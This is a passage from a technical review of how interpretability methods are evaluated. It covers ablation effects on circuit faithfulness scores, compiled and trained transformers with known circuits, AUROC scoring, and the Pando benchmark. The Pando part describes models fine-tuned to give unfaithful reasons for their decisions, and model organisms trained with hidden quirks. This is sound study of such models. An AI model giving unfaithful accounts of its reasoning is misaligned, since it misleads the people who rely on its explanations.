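Restricting every method to linear maps would also make comparisons fairer, but it could miss real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but that no pretrained large language model was known at the time to store a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, though researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. A gap in accuracy between DAS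 and a more flexible method isn't evidence about the model until someone has checked how much the flexible map can do by itself.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, 2024) showed that the choice of ablation changes a circuit's measured faithfulness. Geng and colleagues ask whether such changes lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

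They compare pairs of circuits of equal size. They score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's. They then measure behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, even when the model is wrong. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour has the worse faithfulness score.

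They first made circuits by editing published ones, removing some parts and adding the same number of others. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. One of the four tasks on pretrained models was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. These are the results for pairs of edited circuits on that task:

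| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs | Average loss of behaviour in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling (values from another prompt) | 4.4% | 1.21 points |
| Mean | 6.2% | 1.09 points |
| Zero | 53.4% | 25.52 points |

Choosing between two of these circuits by their zero-ablation scores would be no better than tossing a coin. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions. It misranked 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

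They then ran four automated methods for finding circuits and compared each method's outputs with one another. Under ordinary resampling, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method:

| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss of behaviour in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
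| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

These rates are less alarming than they look because the losses are small. Geng and colleagues test each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so a task with one answer per prompt has 300 answers, and a loss of one to two points is three to six answers. With another 100 prompts, some of these pairs might come out in the opposite order, in which case the faithfulness score would have been right. EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because its circuits are often nearly tied. On Greater-Than, for example, they get an average of 99.70% of answers right. But sampling noise can't explain a 25-point loss under zero ablation.

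Other scores didn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher. All three are calculated from the same ablated runs, so their agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is correct.

Geng and colleagues blame "context distortion". Ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement values. In the example at the start, A ranked below B under zero ablation only because G was set to zero. If G's normal value is restored and the other ablated components stay at zero, A's logit difference is 3 and B's is 1, so A ranks above B again.

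They tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs, chosen because the loss was at least half a point and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of the ablated connections, restoring the selected connections to their values in the intact model. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

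This is good evidence that context can decide which circuit wins. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because with up to 50 attempts per pair, some reversals could happen by chance. The check on new prompts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A useful control would restore connections the same way for correctly ranked pairs and count how often the ranking becomes wrong.

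### Is the behavioural criterion neutral?

The behavioural test also ablates everything outside the circuit, and it always does so by resampling, even when the faithfulness score uses mean or zero ablation. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling often rank circuits differently, but it doesn't show which is right. If the behavioural test had used zero ablation, the scores based on resampling might have looked unreliable instead. In the example with A, B and G, counterfactual ablation would appear to misrank the pair if zero ablation were the standard.

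Geng and colleagues have reasons to prefer resampling. Under resampling, the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 on 99% of answers, and performance generally falls as they replace more of a published circuit. But the published circuit for completing a Python function's documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of answers. Either that circuit is missing something important or resampling disrupts it, and we can't tell which from the score.

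The misrankings under resampling aren't open to this objection, because both measures use the same ablation. They may still arise because KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, while agreement depends only on the top answer. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.51 and the other name 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a much lower KL divergence from the model than one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, but only the second circuit gets the right answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a circuit can match a model's answers without being its mechanism.

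Every test of an isolated circuit requires choosing an ablation method, because something must replace the rest of the model. This is the baseline problem applied to components instead of input features, and the best choice again depends on the question. Resampling or counterfactual ablation suits someone who wants to know which components carry the information that differs between prompts. Zero ablation suits an engineer who plans to shrink the model by deleting everything outside the circuit, since the deleted parts will contribute nothing.

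### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Even a score that everyone accepted would only report what happened during an intervention. The step from that result to "this circuit is how the model does it" needs further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions, borrowing the term from econometrics, and propose that interpretability papers state them. For example:

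| Evidence | Assumption it doesn't test | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect doesn't run through a pathway that is normally inactive | The patch activates a parallel pathway |
| High interchange intervention accuracy | The alignment reflects the model's own variables | The training of the map produced a spurious match |
| Steering with an SAE feature changes behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model | Another SAE splits it into different features |
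| Ablating a neuron has no effect | The model stores the concept in one place | The concept is spread over many neurons |

Under the proposal, a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports the claim. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section and, for each core assumption, offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the evidence that would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

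Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. None of the ten papers in the first had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The coders also found no such section in the 30 papers of the second, but this adds little evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and similar details, where such a section could hardly appear. The proposal doesn't depend on the audits, because a causal claim needs these assumptions however many papers omit them.

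Stating assumptions is useful when they are specific enough to test, though it doesn't make two scores comparable. A standard paragraph copied from paper to paper would achieve nothing. Lin and Liu apply their protocol to the published IOI circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 by activation patching. One assumption is that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task. A researcher can test this by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of GPT-2 intact. If the model still completes the sentences with the right names, other pathways can do the task, even if the circuit has a high faithfulness ratio.

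## Models built to contain a known circuit

Nobody knows for certain which circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a name, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit, or the test used to score it, against the right answer. They can instead specify a mechanism first, build a network that contains it, and see which methods find it.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language for describing what transformers can compute. RASP's elementwise operations act on each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Its select-aggregate operations choose which positions each position reads and average a value over them, as attention heads do.

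This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions read | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and computes every value each variable could take. It converts each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and assigns them to layers. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the running total passed from layer to layer, and writes out the weight matrices.

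For this program, the running total has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The compiled model has four layers:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because the architecture has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer reads each token and writes a 1 into is_x wherever the token is "x".
3. The second attention layer averages is_x over all positions up to the current one and writes the result into frac_prevs.
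4. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the model outputs frac_prevs.

The circuit therefore consists of the MLP in step 2 and the attention head in step 3. Including the first attention layer is a mistake, even if the resulting circuit has a high faithfulness ratio.

### What makes compiled weights unusual

Trained networks seem to represent more features in their activations than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Tracr models instead reserve separate dimensions for each variable through every layer, and most of their weights and activations are exactly zero. Their attention heads either attend to a position or ignore it, with almost nothing in between. They also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most language models.

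A method could exploit these features. For example, it could find the circuit above just by discarding every layer that writes only zeros, but this would fail on GPT-2. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the weights more natural by training a linear map to compress the running total into fewer dimensions. The program above needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. Another program sorts numbers by working out each number's place in the sorted list and then moving the number there. After compression, its model was almost always right, but the outputs of the model's layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, so the program no longer exactly described the new, more natural weights. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each possible place, while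 the compressed one apparently stores the place as a single number.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 86 new transformers, each trained to follow a given circuit. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

They build on interchange intervention training, which turns the swapping test for a carried digit into a training goal. The researchers match each part of the compiled model with a part of the new one, such as a randomly chosen attention head in the same layer. During training, they replace a matched part's value in both models with the value it takes on another input, and penalise the new model if its output then differs from the compiled model's.

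This leaves the unmatched parts unsupervised. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the new model adds up three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A has a match. B and C cancel, so the output is always right, and swapping A also gives the right result. But the answer key leaves out B, even though replacing B at x = 1 with its value at x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

The strict version adds a penalty whenever replacing an unmatched part changes the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Parts outside the circuit often affected the output in models trained without the extra penalty, but had little effect in models trained with it.

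A part outside the circuit can still add a constant, because swapping a constant for itself does not change the output. Zero ablation could change the output by removing that constant. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation but some effect under zero ablation. They say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

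A known circuit therefore can't show which ablation is best. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that a worse circuit scored higher than the known one under zero ablation in 71.7% of pairs, with an average loss of 61 percentage points of behaviour. This isn't independent evidence against zero ablation, because the training used interchange interventions, which didn't guarantee that the known circuit would work with everything else set to zero.

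The weights look more natural, with a distribution close to that of an ordinarily trained model. When Gupta and colleagues removed the parts that ACDC rejects, the strictly trained models also tracked the accuracy of ordinary models more closely than Tracr's models did.

### Scoring against an answer key

Most circuit-finding methods give every edge a score, and the answer key lists which edges are in the circuit. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 on average for a random one, and 0 for a perfectly reversed one.

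Suppose the two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs of one true and one false edge, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare a method that measures effects in logits with one that estimates probabilities. It also requires no ablation at test time, so no method benefits from using the same ablation as the test.

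However, AUROC can overstate a method's accuracy when true edges are rare. If a model has 1,000 edges and a method ranks 50 false ones first, followed by all 10 true ones, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet a circuit made from the method's top 50 edges would contain no true ones.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC did significantly better than all the others except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. In about 74% of comparisons between randomly chosen results, ACDC had a higher AUROC than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a model to keep. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between those two methods.

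### The same methods on known and unknown circuits

Mueller and colleagues trained another model of this kind for MIB. It has six layers with four attention heads each, and it predicts names using a simplified IOI circuit. The table compares each method's AUROC on this model with its rank among the ten methods on two pretrained models. The ranks are based on CMD, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, on the same task.

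| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Place on GPT-2 | Place on Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 2–5 | 1 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 7 | 6 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned values | 0.77 | 8 | 5 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.73 | 2–5 | 4 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 2–5 | 2 |
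| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 10 | 10 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 6 | 7 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | – | – |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 9 | 8 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 1 | 9 |

Random scores should give about 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests that gaps of a few hundredths on this one model mean little.

Spearman's correlation between the known-circuit order and the CMD order is −0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. The mismatch with GPT-2 may not be a fault of the built model, since the two pretrained models' orders correlate at only 0.47 with each other. Exact patching causes much of the mismatch. Without it, the GPT-2 correlation rises to 0.35, though with so few methods, chance could easily produce a value that size.

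Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 means that true edges mostly rank below false ones. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the result, because noisier scores usually pull AUROC towards 0.5. A systematic cause, such as the treatment of negative effects, seems at least as likely. Exact intervention can't fully explain the result, since ACDC also patches edges exactly and was among the best methods in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

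Information flow routes, which doesn't intervene on the model, ranks last on both pretrained models but ties for sixth on the known circuit. Its high AUROC could mean that CMD underrates it or that vector similarity happens to reveal the circuit in this small model, but one model isn't enough to tell which.

Edge attribution patching does better with counterfactual ablation than with mean ablation on both pretrained models, where the test itself uses counterfactual ablation. On the known circuit, where the test uses no ablation, the mean version does slightly better. One would expect this reversal if part of the counterfactual version's lead came from resembling the test, though a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence.

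### Do built models favour certain methods?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in such small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, since a method can fail on a built model because of how the model was built. Plain edge attribution patching did badly on their models but comes close to the best CMD on GPT-2. It relies on a single gradient, so it suffers when gradients are very small, as they were in the built models, possibly because the models had been trained to pass every swap.

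In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on the known circuits of 25 built models, then used it to find circuits in 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and 0.926 when they removed the connections that let it combine information from related edges. This shows that a network can learn to recognise circuits in models of this kind, but some of what it learned may be patterns left by strict training. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to built models.

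They also tried to add models based on 30 more programs, but only 8 passed their check that the trained model reproduced the original. Benchmarks like this may therefore over-represent mechanisms that are easy to train into a model.

Some comparisons cannot be made on small models. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs because each of their models performs only one task and has too few features for the results to mean much.

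One response is to put the known mechanism in a more realistic model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled algorithm's representations layer by layer, so the known algorithm sits inside a model that already does other things. It also mentions two newer alternatives to RASP, ALTA and PSL. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a whole language model into another model's weights.

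Other recent work does not use a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) uses explanations to write and test weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), advanced language models read a game's source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and the units in its second layer worked like on/off switches. Such networks could provide many new test cases, but they look no more natural than Tracr's. The description of the correct circuit is also less certain, because it comes from the designer's notes rather than from a compiler that follows fixed rules.

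### One circuit at several levels of description

InterpBench's training matches whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, so its ground truth is a list of components. Many methods instead score edges, the connections between components, so researchers must convert the list before using it to judge those methods.

Take the earlier example of a model with three parts, P, Q and R, whose known circuit consists of P and R. A method gives its six edges these scores:

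| Edge | Score | True if both ends must be in the circuit | True if the source must be in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| R to output | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Q to R | 0.5 | No | No |
| Q to output | 0.4 | No | No |
| P to Q | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| P to output | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The output counts as part of the circuit. The method does better than chance under the first conversion but not under the second. Geng and colleagues used the second, which is a good rule for running a circuit but a harsher one for judging a ranking, because it counts edges as true even if they carry nothing the task needs.

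*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that keeping all outgoing connections also weakens the test, because a component can then use connections that the discovery method never identified.

The level of description also matters when researchers compare two circuits directly. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared a normal network with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero, and found that the two circuits shared many attention heads but few connections. Much of the overlap in heads came from the rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads, and it dropped sharply when they broke ties at random instead.

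A list of parts or edges also leaves out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits back to the program variables they implement. These variables serve as reference answers for explanations written in plain sentences, which AUROC can't score.

### When a network has several valid circuits

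Using a known circuit as an answer key assumes there is only one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Eighty-five circuits got every answer right when each was run alone, with the rest of the network deleted. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways without contradicting their activations. A search in the other direction started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

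As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks had fewer interpretations when they learned several logic gates at once, up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because adding a connection that doesn't change a working circuit's answers produces another working circuit. The different algorithms are more troubling, because they are incompatible explanations of how the network gets its answer. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation.

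InterpBench's models are less likely than ordinary networks to have several valid circuits for the same behaviour. Strict training requires the parts matched to the known circuit to determine the output and the unmatched parts not to affect it, which should rule out a second pathway through other heads. Several valid circuits may still exist among the edges or inside a head. GPT-2 had no such training, so it may have several circuits for the same behaviour, and a high AUROC on a built model doesn't show which of them a method would return.

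### Giving credit for equivalent explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. Another option is to group equivalent explanations and accept any member of the right group. This requires a definition of equivalence that is looser than having identical edges but stricter than having identical outputs.

Compiled models can produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two RASP programs that detect the letters "ab" in different ways. The compiled models agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters, so no test of outputs on those sequences could tell them apart.

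In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models have equivalent interpretations, they make a variant of one model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether the variant's activations are more similar to its source's or to the other model's. If the two models share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If the variant is always closer to its source, congruity is 0.

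Sun and Toneva tested this on six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count its entries. They used InterpBench's technique to train 100 variants of each program. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore reflected both small and large differences in the algorithm.

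This approach compares two models rather than two explanations of one model, so a researcher would have to build models that implement a proposed circuit before scoring it. It also depends on correctly identifying which parts don't affect the behaviour, which is much of what circuit-finding methods are supposed to discover.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that the circuits researchers actually find are not equivalent. Mahale searched GPT-2 for the IOI circuit under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 returned a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Agreement in the circuits' behaviour was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), whereas different versions of one mechanism should behave alike. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is located in GPT-2's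 early layers, and the next most common was that it is located in the late ones.

This is strong evidence that an analyst's settings can determine the result. It is weaker evidence against grouping equivalent circuits, because 2,492 of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges. Many circuits that small may be unable to do the task, and there is no reason to expect two failed circuits to fail on the same prompts. A fairer test would keep only the circuits that reproduce GPT-2's answers and check whether they agree with one another under intervention.

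## Models trained to follow a hidden rule

Gupta and colleagues built models with a list of the components that should compute the answer. A less demanding kind of test specifies only the model's behaviour. Researchers choose a rule, such as "recommend the car if it does 32 miles per gallon or less", train a model until its answers follow the rule, and check whether a method's output helps someone find the rule. They know which inputs decide the answer but not how the network computes it, so they can check a claim that fuel economy decides the answer, but not a claim about attention heads.

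The simplest planted rule is a shortcut. Suppose researchers insert a made-up word, "zorp", into half of a set of film reviews and label exactly those reviews as positive. A good heatmap for a classifier trained on them should give "zorp" the highest score. A small watermark can serve the same purpose in photographs.

However, a model may not use the cue that researchers planted. If most of the reviews with "zorp" were favourable anyway, the classifier may rely on words like "wonderful" instead. A heatmap that does not highlight "zorp" would then describe the model correctly but fail the test. Researchers can reduce this risk by assigning labels so that nothing except the cue predicts them. They can also delete the cue from reviews after training and check that the model's answer changes.

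### Predicting new decisions

Researchers can check a heatmap directly against a planted word, but they can't check a list of SAE features or a circuit graph this way. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) scores all three on the same scale by measuring how much each helps a reader predict the model's decisions on new inputs.

In their car-purchase scenario, the language model Gemma-2-2B reads a description of a car and answers yes or no. Each description has ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price. The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree, which checks one field at a time. A tree of depth 3 might check whether the car is used, then whether it is black, then whether it costs more than $50,000. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it was more than 95% accurate on new ones.

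They trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three explanation conditions, or 720 in total. (The other scenarios concern choosing films and violating a policy.) The conditions differ in the reasons the model learned to give:

| Condition | What the training answers contained |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Only yes or no |
| Faithful | The answer and a reason from the true rule |
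| Unfaithful | The answer and a reason from another tree with none of the same fields |

The conditions are there because a tool can look useful even when asking the model would have worked just as well. If the model's answers readily reveal its true reasons, a tool may have little to add.

The test has four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model decides on 100 cars.
2. GPT-5.1 reads ten of the decisions, along with one tool's output for the same ten cars, and writes down a rule.
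3. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 cars.
4. The score is the share of the 90 cars on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the fine-tuned model's.

A tool's gain is its accuracy minus that of a baseline, which is the same procedure without a tool. GPT-5.1 reads all the outputs as text, so they don't need a common unit. For one model that says yes to used cars, a gradient-based tool returned ten numbers, led by condition at 7.85 and price at 6.82. An SAE tool returned a long list of features, including one labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" with an attribution of −7.44. Circuit tracing produces graphs so large that Zhong and colleagues had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens.

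They also prove how much a tool could help an ideal reader. Let Y be the decision on a new car X, D the ten examples, V any explanation the model gives, and W the tool's output. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any reader could achieve, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½·I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is conditional mutual information, as in the analysis of ROAR, but in nats instead of bits. If the tool's output adds no information, an ideal reader gains nothing. The upper limit is loose, since it allows a gain of 5 percentage points from only 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits). The lower limit means that a tool can't hurt an ideal reader, who could always ignore it.

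### Results by kind of tool

These are the average accuracies, in percent, over all scenarios and depths:

| What GPT-5.1 received besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
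| Tokens most similar to the activations | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP (relevance patching) is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into the tokens they would produce if they came from the final layer.

Asking the model for its reasons beat every tool when those reasons were faithful, but was worse than having only the examples when they were unfaithful. RelP gained 3.7 to 6.4 points over the baseline, and the plain gradient gained about 3. The other tools ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.5. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points, so the small gains and losses could be noise. The differences should be more precise than those intervals suggest, because Zhong and colleagues tested every tool on the same models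 and examples.

RelP's 5-point gain over the baseline changes with the difficulty of the task and the number of examples. In the no-explanation condition, RelP gained only 2.2 points at depth 1, where the baseline already reached 94.4%. It gained about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 at depth 4. With three examples instead of ten, RelP led the baseline by about 10 points in the no-explanation and unfaithful conditions, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

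Zhong and colleagues also scored whether the recovered rule used the right fields, using F1, which combines the share of fields in the rule that are correct with the share of correct fields that are in the rule. They counted a field as correct only if changing it altered the model's output more than 1% of the time, to exclude planted fields that the model doesn't use. By this measure, RelP's lead over the baseline grew from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4. Accuracy also depends on the rule's cut-off values, and ten examples are too few to determine them all for a tree of depth 4, which uses only four fields but contains 15 questions. RelP is therefore more useful than its accuracy suggests for someone who only wants to know whether a model uses a car's brand.

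### What the scores respond to

To find out why the gradient-based tools did better, Zhong and colleagues turned each output into one score per field and compared models whose rule used a field with models whose rule did not. These are average scores for two fields:

| Score | Brand, not in rule | Brand, in rule | Condition, not in rule | Condition, in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.0 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
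| Logit lens | −9.9 | −9.5 | −4.0 | −3.3 |

RelP scores more than triple when the rule includes the field. Logit-lens scores barely change, and "condition" always scores higher than "brand", perhaps because Gemma is generally more likely to predict that word.

The variance decomposition first measures how much of the variation in scores depends on which field is being scored. It then measures how much more the field's value explains, and finally how much more is explained by whether the field is in the rule. The analysis used the five fields that take only two values, in 80 car-purchase models.

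| Score | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, features that are active here but rare overall | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A related test on all ten fields measured how well each method's scores separated fields in the rule from other fields. RelP scores had an average AUROC of 0.90 and gradient scores 0.85, while SAE and logit-lens scores were at chance.

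These calculations don't use GPT-5.1, so the gradient-based tools' advantage can't come entirely from the reader. The result for SAEs is less conclusive, because their score for a field counts only features whose labels mention that field. A feature labelled "artistic or cultural expressions" would add nothing to any field's score, even if the decision passed through it. The analysis therefore shows that the labels don't reveal the rule, but the features themselves might still contain it.

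### The method or its reader

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measure mixes the quality of a tool with GPT-5.1's ability to use it. Some tools' outputs are also easier to use than others. The gradient and RelP outputs include a summary of ten averages and a hint that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule, while the circuit graph leaves GPT-5.1 to work out which of its many features matter. If the 2.3-point loss from circuit tracing is real, it must be due to GPT-5.1, since extra information can't make an ideal reader less accurate.

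GPT-5.1 also doesn't get everything it could from the ten examples. A simple program generated 200,000 random trees and made predictions by a vote among those that fit the examples. It was 77.1% accurate in the no-explanation condition, against 75.0% for GPT-5.1 with the same examples. In the unfaithful condition it reached 78.5%, almost as high as GPT-5.1 with RelP. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. Still, some of a tool's gain may come from helping GPT-5.1 use the examples better, rather than from new information about the model.

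In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours improving the procedure, which raised accuracy on the development models from 78.0% to 83.4%. Switching from plain gradients to RelP contributed only 0.8 points of the gain. Most of the rest came from changes in presentation, such as showing only the top four fields, suggesting candidate rules and telling GPT-5.1 to start simple. The gains over plain RelP were smaller on new scenarios. The agent also tried SAE features in several formats without success, which is some evidence that formatting alone doesn't explain their poor results.

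The reader is inconsistent too. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) ran the RelP procedure five times on one depth-3 model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower.

| Run | Fields in the recovered rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 0.76 |
| 2 | Interior, price, fuel economy | 0.87 |
| 3 | Interior, condition, drivetrain | 0.47 |
| 4 | Fuel economy | 0.57 |
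| 5 | Interior, price | 0.77 |

The standard deviation is 0.16, more than three times RelP's average lead over the baseline, so we would learn almost nothing from comparing two tools on one such model with one run each. A tool's average is much more reliable. Even if all 240 models in a condition varied this much, the reader's inconsistency would add only about one percentage point of uncertainty to the average. On a depth-1 model, all five runs found the correct rule and scored 1.00.

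The table also shows that accurate predictions don't require a correct explanation. The three most accurate runs all used price, which isn't in the true rule. Run 4 named only one field, which was correct, but its predictions were less accurate than those of run 1, which named one correct and one incorrect field. Run 4 still had the higher F1, at 0.5 compared with 0.4 for run 1.

An experiment could separate the tool's effect from the reader's by reducing every output to ten field scores, presenting them identically with the same hint, and including a control with scores taken from a different model. Any gain from the control's scores would have to come from the format. But reducing SAE features to field scores would again depend on the features' labels.

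### The same behaviour installed in different ways

The studies so far varied the reader and the rule but used nearly the same training technique. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied the technique. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a chosen behaviour so that they can study it. The researchers built 61 of them from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

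They used seven training techniques. One added the quirk to OLMo's original preference training, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The other six trained a finished model further, using DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on chat transcripts, or fine-tuning on documents about the quirk, each with and without unrelated data.

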